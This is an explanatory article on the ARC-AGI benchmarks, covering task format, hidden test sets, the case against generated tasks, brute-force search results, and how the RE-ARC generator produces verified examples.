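# Hand-written tasks and task generators in the ARC-AGI benchmarks

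## What an ARC-AGI task is and how the task sets are divided

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of three benchmarks that test whether an AI system can solve problems it has not met before. The first two versions are sets of puzzles on small coloured grids, and the third is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. People write the puzzles and games by hand, and the organisation behind the benchmarks keeps some of them secret. Other researchers have written programs that generate ARC-like puzzles, often in very large numbers, and have used these puzzles to train solvers or to check what a solver has learned. A puzzle can be new in more than one way, and much of the argument over ARC-AGI scores is about which kind of newness a puzzle has.

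François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it did not know beforehand. In April 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions on the benchmarks and tests commercial models on them. The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, which kept the puzzle format but made the puzzles harder, often by having several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games.

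### One task, solved step by step

A *task* is one ARC puzzle. It has a few *demonstration pairs*, each an input grid next to its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs whose outputs the solver has to work out. The same hidden rule connects input and output in every pair. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy task on grids of two cells by two, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 can be read as an empty background:

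```
          input     output

pair 1     1 0       1 1
           0 0       1 1

pair 2     0 0       4 4
           4 0       4 4

pair 3     0 0       6 6
           6 0       6 6

test       0 0       ? ?
           0 8       ? ?
```

The first pair alone fits both "fill the grid with the colour of the top-left cell" and "fill the grid with 1s". The second pair rules out both, because its top-left cell is 0 and its output is all 4s. A solver who looks only at the second and third pairs might conclude that the output takes the colour of the bottom-left cell, but then the first output would have been all 0s. "Find the one coloured cell and fill the grid with its colour" fits all three pairs. In the test input the coloured cell is at the bottom right, where no demonstration had one, and the rule still gives the correct output, four 8s.

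The rules "fill the grid with the largest number" and "fill the grid with the rarest colour" also fit the three pairs. Both give four 8s on the test input, so a solver who picked either one would still get the right answer. On a grid with three 5s and a single 0, the first rule would give 5s and the second would give 0s. Three or four examples never determine a rule completely, so the format relies on solvers finding the same rule natural that the author had in mind.

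### Format and scoring

Real tasks look like the toy one but are bigger. A grid can have 1 to 30 rows and 1 to 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten colours. In the original set, Chollet counted an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task and usually one test input. He found a median grid height of 9 and a median width of 10.

The solver has to build the output grid from scratch, including choosing its height and width. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Guessing is hopeless because ten colours can fill a grid of nine rows by ten columns in 10^90 ways. Chollet originally allowed three trials per test input, to cover slightly ambiguous tasks and slips in filling in the grid. Both people and machines now get two trials, according to the notes that accompany the ARC-AGI-2 data, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*.

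Scoring has also become slightly more lenient. In 2019, a task with two test inputs earned credit only if both answers were right. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a study of open models on ARC-AGI-2, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) describe the current competition score as the average, over all tasks, of the fraction of test inputs answered correctly. The 120 public evaluation tasks contain 172 test inputs, so partial credit is possible on a fair number of them.

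### Core Knowledge

Every puzzle presupposes something. Chollet tried to list what ARC presupposes and to keep it close to what psychologists call *Core Knowledge*, the basic notions that humans seem to have from birth or soon after. The list has four parts:

- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour form a thing. The thing persists when noise or another object covers part of it, and objects can affect each other by contact.
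- **Goals.** Some input and output grids make most sense as the start and end of a purposeful movement, such as a line that finds its way around an obstacle. Chollet thought this notion useful for ARC and perhaps not strictly necessary.
- **Numbers.** Tasks involve counting, comparing, sorting by size, and simple addition and subtraction, with quantities below about ten.
- **Elementary geometry and topology.** Tasks use lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

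The tasks use no language, no pictures of real things and no facts about the world. The toy task needs almost nothing from the list beyond seeing one cell as distinct from its background. The restriction is meant to make comparisons between people and programs fair. If both start from roughly these notions, a difference in their scores can't come from one knowing more history or English. Chollet conceded that the exact nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it well.

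The Foundation checks separately that ordinary people can solve the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing that benchmark's candidate tasks on 407 people from varied professions. The evaluation sets include only tasks that at least two participants solved independently. Overall, participants solved 66% of the test pairs they attempted.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

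The Foundation divides tasks into sets by who can see them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page gives the set sizes for the first version, ARC Prize's guide with the toy task gives them for the second, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives them for the third.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
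| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | 25 demonstration | 55 | 55 |

Anyone can download the *public* tasks with their answers. The training tasks introduce the format and the Core Knowledge notions, and developers may train on them freely. The public evaluation tasks are for trying out a finished system. They work for this only if the developer has neither studied them nor repeatedly adjusted the system to raise its score on them, and outsiders can't check either condition.

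The *private* tasks are used only in the prize competition. Entrants submit a program, which runs without internet access, so no task leaves the machine. This also excludes the large commercial models, which run on their owners' servers. For ARC-AGI-2, the program gets four Nvidia L4 graphics processors and at most twelve hours.

For those models the Foundation added a *semi-private* set in mid-2024. It sends these tasks to outside companies through the interfaces that ordinary customers use. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree to retain no data. The set is called "semi-private" because ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage may still occur over time.

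A solver can score very differently on tasks its developer could study and on unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared several solvers' scores on public and semi-private evaluation tasks in 2024. The program that won the 2020 competition, known by its author's username icecuber, solved 39% of the public tasks and 17% of the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% and 5%. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write many candidate programs per task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. His method solved 42% of the public tasks and 43% of the semi-private ones.

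Tuning on visible tasks probably doesn't explain all of icecuber's drop, because the sets also differed in difficulty. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that solvers had generally found the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 easier than the private ones. For ARC-AGI-2 they therefore assigned tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the sets, which makes a gap between public and hidden scores easier to interpret. The Foundation's rules for verifying outside submissions reflect this difference between the benchmarks, counting a public and a semi-private score as consistent if they are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1 and within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2.

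On ARC-AGI-3 the margin is 15 points, and the Foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. In its April 2026 paper, the Foundation calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

### Developer-aware generalization

The secrecy is meant to ensure that the tasks are new to a system's developers as well as to the system. Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. *System-centric generalization* is success on situations that the system has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalization* is success on situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

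The toy task shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a programmer sees the rule in the three demonstration pairs and writes a two-line program that finds the coloured cell and fills the grid. Every input is new to the program, and it gets every one right, so by the system-centric standard it generalizes perfectly. But the programmer did all the inferring, and the program would be useless on any other task. Chollet therefore treats the developer as part of the system. Whatever the developer already knew then counts as known, and the program gets no credit for it.

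A hidden test set enforces this standard for individual tasks without relying on developers' promises not to look, because a developer who has not seen a task cannot have solved it in advance. Developers can still prepare for ARC puzzles in general, since they know the test will consist of them. With ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation extended the standard to cover this general preparation too. Its official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would not meet the standard, even if every game in the test were new to it and its developers.

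### New instances and new rules

Suppose now that a program makes the test items. It matters a great deal what the program varies.

In the toy task, the coloured cell can be in any of four places on a two-by-two grid and have any of nine colours, so there are 36 possible inputs. The task shows four of them. An *instance generator* is a program that makes new examples of one known rule, in this case by picking a place and a colour at random and then filling in the output. Many of these grids will be new to the solver. A solver that has the rule will get them all right, but so will one that has only stored a table of all 36 inputs and their outputs. Real tasks allow far too many inputs for a complete table, but the generated grids still all obey one rule, which a solver needs to find only once.

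A *task generator* makes new rules, each with its own demonstration pairs. One call might yield "fill the grid with the most common colour", and the next "move the coloured cell to the opposite corner". A solver that knows the first rule still has to work out the second.

RE-ARC, introduced in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024), is the standard example of an instance generator. It has a separate program for each of the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and each program can produce at least 10,000 different examples. Together they can produce at least four million grid pairs, but these follow only 400 rules. Hodel distinguishes between within-task generalization, where a model solves further examples of a task it has learned, and across-task generalization, where it solves different tasks, and calls the second "much more relevant".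 Chollet made the same distinction in 2019 using video games. Some benchmarks tested game-playing programs on newly generated levels of a game they had trained on. Chollet considered success on these tests local generalization, the weakest kind, and proposed testing the programs on related but different games.

A common design for task generators, which *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses, builds a rule by combining a function that selects objects with a function that transforms them. Twenty selection functions and twenty transformation functions would give 400 combinations. Nguyen and Trinh took this approach much further, with a small formal language in which every valid program is a rule. The first version of the language allowed 129,600 programs. Another design has a language model write new generator programs modeled on existing ones.

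Counting programs overstates the number of rules, however, because different programs can implement the same rule. Nguyen and Trinh checked for this in a later, larger version of the language by running 89,600 candidate programs on a fixed collection of test grids. They discarded 35,128 programs (39%) that behaved exactly like another candidate, either directly or after a rotation or reflection.

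A task can be called "novel" because its grids are new, even if everyone knows its rule, or because the rule itself is new. All the rules a generator produces share its vocabulary, so a developer who knows that vocabulary knows a good deal even about rules the generator hasn't produced yet. This is the root of Chollet's objection to building a test with a generator.

The border between a new instance and a new rule isn't always clear either. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses the ARC-AGI-1 task a85d4709. Its demonstrations are three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. ARC-GEN, a second collection of generators, keeps the same grid size and rule. RE-ARC allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions, and lets the region that contains the odd cell determine the colour.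 Both versions fit every demonstration, but Beger and colleagues point out that a solver who has seen only the original task has little reason to think of regions. Hodel anticipated this difficulty and wrote that the true transformation behind a task "is not well-defined".

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation had reviewers compare tasks side by side and judge two redundant if a single program would probably solve both. By that test, the narrow and wide versions of a85d4709 count as one task, because a program that handles regions also handles single cells. But a solver that has inferred only the narrow rule would still fail on the wide grids.

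## Why the tasks were written by hand and partly kept secret

In 1998, before Chollet designed ARC, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-Test, which asks machines to continue letter sequences produced by short computer programs. Chollet described the C-Test as related to ARC, but he considered it an advantage that ARC tasks are "in majority not programmatically generated", a wording that allows for a few that are. He had two objections to generators. They are easily confused, but a test can avoid one and still be open to the other.

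One objection to making all the tasks with a single fixed program, which Chollet calls a "master" program, is that a developer who works out the program can solve every task it will ever produce. Chollet expected working out the program to be feasible, because somebody had to write it and it is therefore presumably simple.

The other reason is to prevent practice. Chollet argues that in an ideal intelligence benchmark, nobody should be able to get a high score by using unlimited training data. The benchmark should therefore avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, and should be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance".

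### A toy generator and how to beat it

Suppose a test author writes 20 basic operations on grids, such as mirroring the grid, deleting the smallest object or letting everything drop to the bottom edge. A program then makes each task by chaining up to three of these operations. There are 20 chains of one step, 20 × 20 = 400 of two steps and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 of three, for a total of 8,420. The number of distinct rules is a little lower because some chains have the same effect (mirroring twice, for example, leaves the grid unchanged).

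A solver for this test needs no insight into any task. It can run each of the 8,420 rules on the demonstration inputs, discard those that give a wrong output, and apply one that remains to the test input. With three demonstration pairs, checking the rules takes at most 25,260 runs, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds.

The solver's developer does have to know the 20 operations. But if the test author publishes 400 sample tasks, each operation will appear in them about 59 times, and a patient reader will find them all. Keeping the real test secret doesn't help either. It stops developers from studying the hidden tasks in advance, but they don't need to, because those tasks come from the same 8,420 rules and the solver gets them right anyway.

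The author could allow longer chains of operations. Chains of up to six give about 67 million rules, which makes the solver's search harder, but a computer can still get through them. The longer chains would add more difficulty for people, few of whom could work out a six-step rule from three examples.

ARC avoids this attack because it has no list of operations to recover. Chollet deliberately did not define the space of tasks formally. A task can be anything that grid pairs can express and that needs only Core Knowledge. Chollet suggested that a solver could search through programs written in a small language for grid transformations, much like the toy solver. But he warned that it could be hard to design a language that can express every solution, because nobody can write down what all the tasks are.

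### Buying a score with practice

The practice objection applies even to a generator too intricate for any outsider to reconstruct. A developer who can run it can still train a neural network on a hundred million of its puzzles, and the network will then do well on the next one because it has trained on similar ones. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in turning experience into skill, and a score achieved with that much practice is weak evidence of such efficiency. He therefore gave ARC a fixed set of training tasks and tried to choose tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data".

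This rule applies only to whoever writes the test. Anyone else may write a generator of ARC-like puzzles, and Hodel's RE-ARC generates new examples of all 400 public training tasks. Test-takers can still practice, but writing the test by hand makes good practice material harder to produce, because outsiders have to guess what the hidden tasks are like, and it probably makes that material less faithful to the test. In 2024 Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that anyone who trains a model on millions or billions of similar puzzles is relying on some overlap between those puzzles and the ones in the test. Only experiments can show how much overlap there is, and so how much practice can help.

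### Answers that give themselves away

Writing tasks by hand should also reduce another risk Chollet mentioned, that a test contains a shortcut its author never intended. RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles from 2019, shows how a generator can create such a shortcut. Its puzzles imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic IQ test. Each shows a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight choices, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

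The generator made each of the seven wrong choices by changing one attribute of the correct figure. Suppose three of them differ from it in colour, two in size and two in shape. Then five of the eight choices have the correct colour, six have the correct size and six have the correct shape. A solver that picks the most common colour, size and shape among the choices will find the right answer without looking at the puzzle. Neural networks learned to do this, and scored far above the 12.5% expected from random guessing when they received only the eight choices.

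The flaw in RAVEN was in the routine that generated wrong answers, not in the rules behind the puzzles. The routine probably looked harmless to whoever wrote it, but the program repeated it in every puzzle. A human author can make the same kind of mistake, but is less likely to repeat it identically thousands of times. ARC tasks also can't be solved with this particular shortcut, because solvers draw the answer themselves rather than choose from a list.

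### The C-Test and rules that are hard to recover

RAVEN supports Chollet's distrust of generators, but it doesn't show that every generator can be exploited. The C-Test's defenders have a good reply to the master-program argument.

To make a C-Test question, a computer runs a very short program in a minimal programming language and records the letters it prints. The solver sees the start of the sequence and has to continue it. Each question must pass a check that Hernández-Orallo calls *unquestionability*, meaning that no other program of about the same length may fit the visible letters and continue differently. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c under the rule "the nth letter n times", but d under the rule "one a, then every later letter twice". Both rules are about equally short, so the test rejects the question.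 ARC has no such formal check, which is why several rules could fit the demonstrations of the toy task in the previous section.

The C-Test measures the difficulty of a question with a quantity called Levin's Kt. For a program *p* that produces the sequence, add its length in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it runs:

Kt = min over *p* of [ length(*p*) + log₂ steps(*p*) ]

This formula comes from a search method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin described in 1973. The method tries all programs side by side and gives more running time to the shorter ones. Finding a program of length ℓ that needs *t* steps takes roughly 2^ℓ × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ *t*. So Kt measures how long a blind search would take, on a scale where each additional bit doubles the search time.

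Even if a solver's developer knows everything about the generator, including its language and source code, the time needed to find a rule by search grows with the rule's length. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, with rules that run for 100 steps, the search takes about a ten-thousandth of a second for a 10-bit rule, around 30 hours for a 40-bit rule, and more than 3,600 years for a 60-bit rule.

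Chollet is too quick to infer simple tasks from a simple generator. A program a few lines long can write random programs of any length, most of which are hard to infer from their outputs. The toy generator with 20 operations was weak because it had only 8,420 possible rules, or about 13 bits. Cryptography relies on the same asymmetry through *one-way functions*, which would be easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Hernández-Orallo writes that such functions would reassure anyone whose test depends on problems that are easy to check and hard to solve, but that nobody has yet proved they exist.

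His 2026 paper puts the idea into practice with language models. A cheap model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents sequences by combining facts and operations. The paper then measures the difficulty of each question with a small open model, Qwen3-14B. Difficulty is roughly the number of bits in the least surprising hint that lets the small model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. The hint "British peerage and ROYGBIV colors", for instance, contributes 54 bits. Of 151 candidate questions, 51 passed every check. On those, the rank correlation between difficulty and the success of twelve language models was −0.79. For the strongest of the twelve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell below one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest question was about 380 bits, so a weak system had written questions that a much stronger one usually got wrong.

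Only ten questions are above 190 bits, so the shape of that region is uncertain. Some of the generated questions were also flawed. One asked for the Fibonacci numbers with only their last digit kept, but the five terms it showed were all below 10, so the digit rule had no visible effect. Hernández-Orallo found three such cases among the 51 and reports that removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84. He also didn't test the practice objection, since nobody trained a model on thousands of these sequences before giving it the exam. The billion-year figures computed from Kt apply to blind search, which a trained network doesn't use.

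A more basic difficulty for ARC is that its tasks have to be easy for ordinary people, and a rule that is hard for a computer search to recover is usually hard for people too. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) reports early results with the original C-Test in which the human success rate falls as Kt rises and is very small from difficulty 8 upward, though the test had sequences of difficulty 9, 12 and 14. An ARC task is presumably easy for a person because its rule is short when expressed in notions people already have. Writing those notions into a programming language makes the rule short for a computer search as well. A generator can defeat a search by making its rules long, but it can't make them very long if the tasks have to stay easy for people.

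In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter report the complaint that the C-Test is static, because the solver only watches a sequence and never acts on anything. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are open to the same complaint. Hernández-Orallo observes that Chollet's paper took its formal definition of intelligence from the same branch of mathematics as the C-Test, but that ARC itself doesn't use the definition. People made most of the tasks by hand and judged their difficulty by how other people did on them.

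### Brute-force search on the hand-written tasks

Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC might be open to shortcuts even though its tasks were written by hand. The 1,000 tasks might overlap in their concepts, which could let a solver succeed "without featuring intelligence". He planned public competitions partly to find out whether such a shortcut existed, and expected competitors to find it quickly if it did.

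The first competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, and used 100 of the private tasks. The winning program, icecuber, solved about 20% of them, while no entry based on deep learning got above 1%. Icecuber's author had studied the public tasks and written 142 elementary grid transformations by hand. The program searched for chains of these that reproduced the demonstrations, as the toy solver does on a smaller scale. The 142 transformations give about 2.9 million chains of up to three steps and about 409 million of up to four.

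The entries' combined result is more informative than the winner's score. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team, and that all these teams used some form of brute-force program search. The report concludes that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 is too vulnerable to such searches to provide a useful signal about general intelligence.

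The 49% figure is a generous upper bound, because it counts a task as solved if any entry got it right. A real combined solver would have to pick the right answers out of many wrong ones within a few permitted attempts. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, a 2024 post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives 31% for an actual combination of the top two methods. Still, simple searches through prepared lists of operations could solve up to half of these hidden tasks, even though people had written them by hand so that nobody could prepare for them.

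Later brute-force searches did better. Chollet and colleagues report that the best single entry, by Agnis Liukis, scored 40%. They also estimate that a related method, in which a language model writes candidate programs, could reach 85% if it wrote about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that breadth-first search could solve ARC-AGI if compute were unlimited, and that this would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre.

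Besides hand-written tasks and secrecy, the competition relied on a third safeguard, a limit on computing time. The 2024 rules gave each program under 12 hours for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task. A program would have to run nearly a million chains a second to try all chains of up to four of the 142 operations in that time. The limit discourages blind search, but it is no evidence that the tasks are new.

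People can disagree about what a successful search shows. Chollet had recommended searching through programs, and he regarded putting human-like Core Knowledge into a programming language as critical to progress in AI, but he objects to search that succeeds by sheer volume. Mitchell compares this kind of search to chess computers, which look ahead through vast numbers of moves, while strong human players recognise the type of position and search rather little. She doubts that a solver has done any abstraction if it needs thousands of candidate programs for one small grid, even if its answer is right.

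### Authors have habits too

The 2020 results also bear on Chollet's premise that human authors are more varied than a program. Icecuber's author wrote the 142 operations after looking at public tasks, and they also worked on hidden tasks the author had never seen. This was possible only because the hidden tasks drew partly on the same ideas as the public ones.

Ordinary intelligence tests have the same problem. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a computer program for IQ-test questions that they called "fairly elementary". In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain that the program exploited the fact that most IQ questions they had seen belonged to a small number of formats, such as inserting a missing number in the middle or at the end of a series. The people who wrote those questions had kept to conventions that a program could follow without understanding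 anything.

The comparison with IQ tests is only indirect, because IQ-test authors have reason to be conventional and ARC's authors have reason not to be. Unlike a generator, a person's habits can't be run to produce a million more tasks in the same style, and no file lists all the operations that person uses. An outsider has to infer them from a few hundred examples and will miss the rare ones. An author who notices a habit can also break it, which a fixed program can't do. Still, if a small team writes all the tasks, the public ones are a sample of how that team thinks, and hand-writing protects the hidden ones only to the extent that the team keeps writing tasks that people who have studied the sample wouldn't expect.

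### How secrecy wears out

The hidden sets keep developers from solving the tasks in advance. They became more important with large language models, which can learn published answers without anyone intending it. ARC Prize notes that many of these models were trained on data from GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosts the public evaluation tasks, their solutions and other people's solver programs.

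A hidden set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, even if no task leaks. Suppose a team submits a program and gets 31%, then adds one operation, submits again and gets 32%. The new operation probably solves one of the hundred hidden tasks, so the team keeps it. If another addition lowers the score, the team drops it. After many rounds, the program fits these hundred tasks better than it would fit a new hundred. A team could also submit programs designed to probe the set, such as one that answers only if the input grid is square.

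A score on 100 tasks, each marked right or wrong, can take 101 values, so it reveals at most 6.7 bits of information, and usually much less because successive scores are so alike. The problem is how many scores were given out. The private set of ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same from 2019 on, and all four competitions up to 2024 used its 100 tasks for their running leaderboards. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants had received roughly 10,000 scores. This figure is clearly rough, since they also count 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams in 2024 alone.

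Reusing the same test tasks inflates the top score on a leaderboard, even if nobody uses earlier scores to adjust their program. If 100 equally good programs each had an independent 50% chance of solving each task, the luckiest would score about 62%. In practice, entrants copy from each other and their programs tend to solve the same tasks, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with every entry.

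Chollet and colleagues call the danger of overfitting significant but don't measure it. ARC Prize's 2024 check, which ran older winners on the new semi-private tasks, provides a partial measurement. Icecuber had scored about 20% on the private set in 2020 and got 17% on the semi-private one. The difference is well within chance, so four years of leaderboard pressure don't seem to explain Icecuber's private-set score, which isn't surprising for a program from the first competition. Overfitting is a greater concern for programs that came later, after thousands of returned scores, and the check provides little evidence about them.

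Icecuber scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize suggested four possible causes: the small size of the sets, contamination of models with published answers, overfitting to public examples, and differences in difficulty between the sets. Of these, only overfitting and difficulty could explain icecuber's drop. The 22-point gap is almost five times its standard error, so chance can't account for it, and icecuber has no training data to contaminate because it searches a hand-written list of operations.

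Greenblatt's method scored about the same on both sets, which suggests that the semi-private tasks weren't harder for every method. But a language model may fail on different tasks than a brute-force search does, so the comparison can't separate the two remaining causes.

### What a hundred tasks can measure

Writing tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so hidden sets are small, and small sets give imprecise scores. If a solver has the same probability *p* of solving each task and the set has *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a solver at 50% on 100 tasks, that is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. The score would fall between 40% and 60% on about 95% of such sets.

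The error is smaller near the ends of the scale. It is 4 points for a score of 20% and 3.6 points for a score of 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize. A solver with a true accuracy of 80% could therefore pass the threshold by chance, and one with a true accuracy of 88% could miss it.

Many differences on the 2024 leaderboard were smaller than this. The team MindsAI scored 55.5% and the ARChitects 53.5%, and the next four entries scored 40%, 40%, 37% and 37%. Since all the programs faced the same tasks, comparisons between them are more precise than the error of a single score suggests. If two programs solve mostly the same tasks, only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. But a gap of two points is still a net difference of about two tasks.

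Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, which a generator could easily supply. With ten thousand generated tasks, the standard error at a score of 50% would be half a percentage point. But that precision would apply only to tasks from that generator, and a precise score of 99% would not be useful if the solver had worked out the generator. For hand-written tasks, the standard error formula is somewhat idealised because it assumes that the hundred tasks are a random sample from a larger collection, which nobody has defined for ARC.

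### Where new tasks could come from

In 2019, Chollet described writing tasks by hand as labour-intensive, hard to scale and liable to produce a set with too little variety. He noted that testing developer-aware generalization takes a constant supply of substantially new tasks, which hand-writing would not keep up with. His alternatives involve programs that generate tasks.

In one of them, the solver works on a single task and can request new test inputs from a program as often as it likes. It proposes an output for each input and learns whether it was right, until it answers reliably. Its score is the amount of feedback it needed. The test itself includes an instance generator, which does no harm as long as the rule is new to the solver and its developers. This design would also replace ARC's all-or-nothing scoring, another weakness on Chollet's list, with a measure much closer to his definition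 of intelligence as efficient learning.

Another proposal extends his idea of testing game-playing systems on unfamiliar games. A system trained on 16 of the characters in the battle game *Dota 2* would have to learn to play new characters, and it would be scored on how much experience it needed to reach a set level of skill.

The most ambitious proposal is a "teacher" program that keeps learning while it makes new tasks. It would look for tasks that are new and challenging for a given solver but still solvable, and the solver would improve in turn. Chollet objected to a *static* master program, but because the teacher would keep changing, there would be no fixed program to reverse-engineer. He wanted it to draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, so that it wouldn't run out of new kinds of tasks.

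Chollet did not build the adaptive teacher, and it would conflict with his own requirement that a benchmark give the same result whoever runs it, because it would give different solvers different tests. Someone would also have to check that people can solve the tasks it generates.

In 2024, Mitchell made a more modest proposal, to replace the fixed set of 100 tasks with one that changes continually. She cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Changing the tasks would slow how quickly competitors learn about the hidden set from the scores returned to them. It would also require a steady supply of new tasks, each about as hard as the one it replaced, or scores from different months would not be comparable. Chollet had intended to keep adding tasks, possibly by asking the public for them, but the private set that competitors faced in November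 2024 was still the one from 2019.

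## How RE-ARC and later generators turn one task into thousands of examples

Making more examples of an existing task is much easier than making a new task, because somebody has already thought of the rule. Each task comes with only about three demonstration pairs, far fewer than most machine-learning methods need, so researchers could hardly run controlled experiments on how such methods learn a single ARC rule. In 2024, Hodel built RE-ARC by working out the rule behind each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and writing a program for each that draws new examples at random. Two later collections, ARC-GEN and ARC-TGI, are similar but differ from RE-ARC in how far the new examples may stray from the originals and in whether the examples have to work together as a puzzle.

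### Drawing one example from scratch

RE-ARC generates every example from scratch. Augmentation, which rotates, mirrors or recolours existing examples, is quicker, but Hodel rejected it as a general method because it adds little variety and can break a task. For instance, if the rule is "let everything fall to the bottom edge", rotating the input and output grids by 90 degrees makes things fall sideways.

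Task 543a7ed5 is a convenient illustration. Its inputs show pink rectangles, some of them with holes, on a cyan background. In the output, each rectangle has a green border one cell wide, and the holes are yellow. Here is a reduced example with a single rectangle, in the usual ARC colour numbers (3 is green, 4 yellow, 6 pink and 8 cyan):

```
input            output

8 8 8 8 8 8      3 3 3 3 3 8
8 6 6 6 8 8      3 6 6 6 3 8
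8 6 8 6 8 8      3 6 4 6 3 8
8 6 6 6 8 8      3 6 6 6 3 8
8 8 8 8 8 8      3 3 3 3 3 8
8 8 8 8 8 8      8 8 8 8 8 8
```

The original grids all measure 15 by 15 and contain three rectangles, but the rule would also work with other grid sizes and numbers of rectangles. Hodel aimed to randomise whatever the rule doesn't fix, over as wide a range as seemed reasonable, so RE-ARC's version of this task varies the grid size, the number of rectangles and the colours. For most tasks, the generator draws height and width separately, since neither depends on the other. Hodel kept ARC's limits of ten colours and 30 rows or columns, though the programs could have exceeded them.

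Some values have to stay the same. The original inputs contain neither green nor yellow, so if those two colours changed from pair to pair, nobody could tell from a new input which colours to use.

Many tasks contain irregular objects rather than rectangles. To make one, the generator typically picks a number of cells and a maximum height and width, adds neighbouring cells one at a time until the object is big enough, and then colours it. Next, it places the object on the grid. Suppose the generator has put a three-by-three square near the middle of a ten-by-ten grid and wants to add another. Of the 64 possible positions, 25 overlap with the first square, so a random choice fails 39% of the time. One solution is *rejection sampling*, where the generator checks each random choice and draws again if it doesn't work. On crowded grids almost every draw would fail, so for tasks where Hodel expected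 this, the generator first lists the free positions and picks one of them.

The generator also has to produce the output. It usually builds both grids together, but for some tasks it is simpler to start with the output. Suppose a rule shrinks the input by replacing each two-by-two block of one colour with a single cell. A random four-by-four grid has a one in a trillion chance of being a valid input, because each of its four blocks must be a single colour. The generator can instead create any two-by-two output and enlarge each cell into a block. Hodel used this method when a rule could run in reverse and the reverse was easier to program.

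Another shortcut applies to tasks that work in any orientation. The generator draws the input and output grids in one orientation, then applies the same random rotation or reflection to both.

Each generator is a single Python function that returns one input-output pair per call. The median generator has 40 lines, with 10 calls to Python's random-number library and 22 calls to ARC-DSL, a small language for grid operations that Hodel published in 2023. Most generators can produce far more than the minimum of 10,000 different examples. The two-by-two toy task has only 36 possible inputs, so its generator would also have to allow larger grids to reach that minimum.

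### A second program to check the first

People can't check millions of examples by eye, and they make careless mistakes on the complicated ones. Hodel therefore wrote a *verifier* for each task, a program that computes the correct output for any valid input. RE-ARC runs the verifier on each new input and keeps the example only if the result matches the generator's output.

The check is useful because the two programs reach the output in different ways. The generator for 543a7ed5 has a list of where the rectangles and holes are, so it can paint the borders without analysing the grid. The verifier gets only the finished input and has to find the rectangles and holes itself. If the generator accidentally put a hole at the edge of a rectangle, open to the background, it would still paint the gap yellow. A verifier that looks for enclosed areas would not, so RE-ARC would discard the example.

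Verifiers are short too, with a median of 18 calls to ARC-DSL, and many build on solutions Hodel had already written in that language for the original tasks. For the median task, RE-ARC produces about 1,000 different verified examples a second. At that rate, generating 10,000 examples of each of the 400 tasks would take a little over an hour. Some tasks are slower, for example because their generators produce many invalid or duplicate examples.

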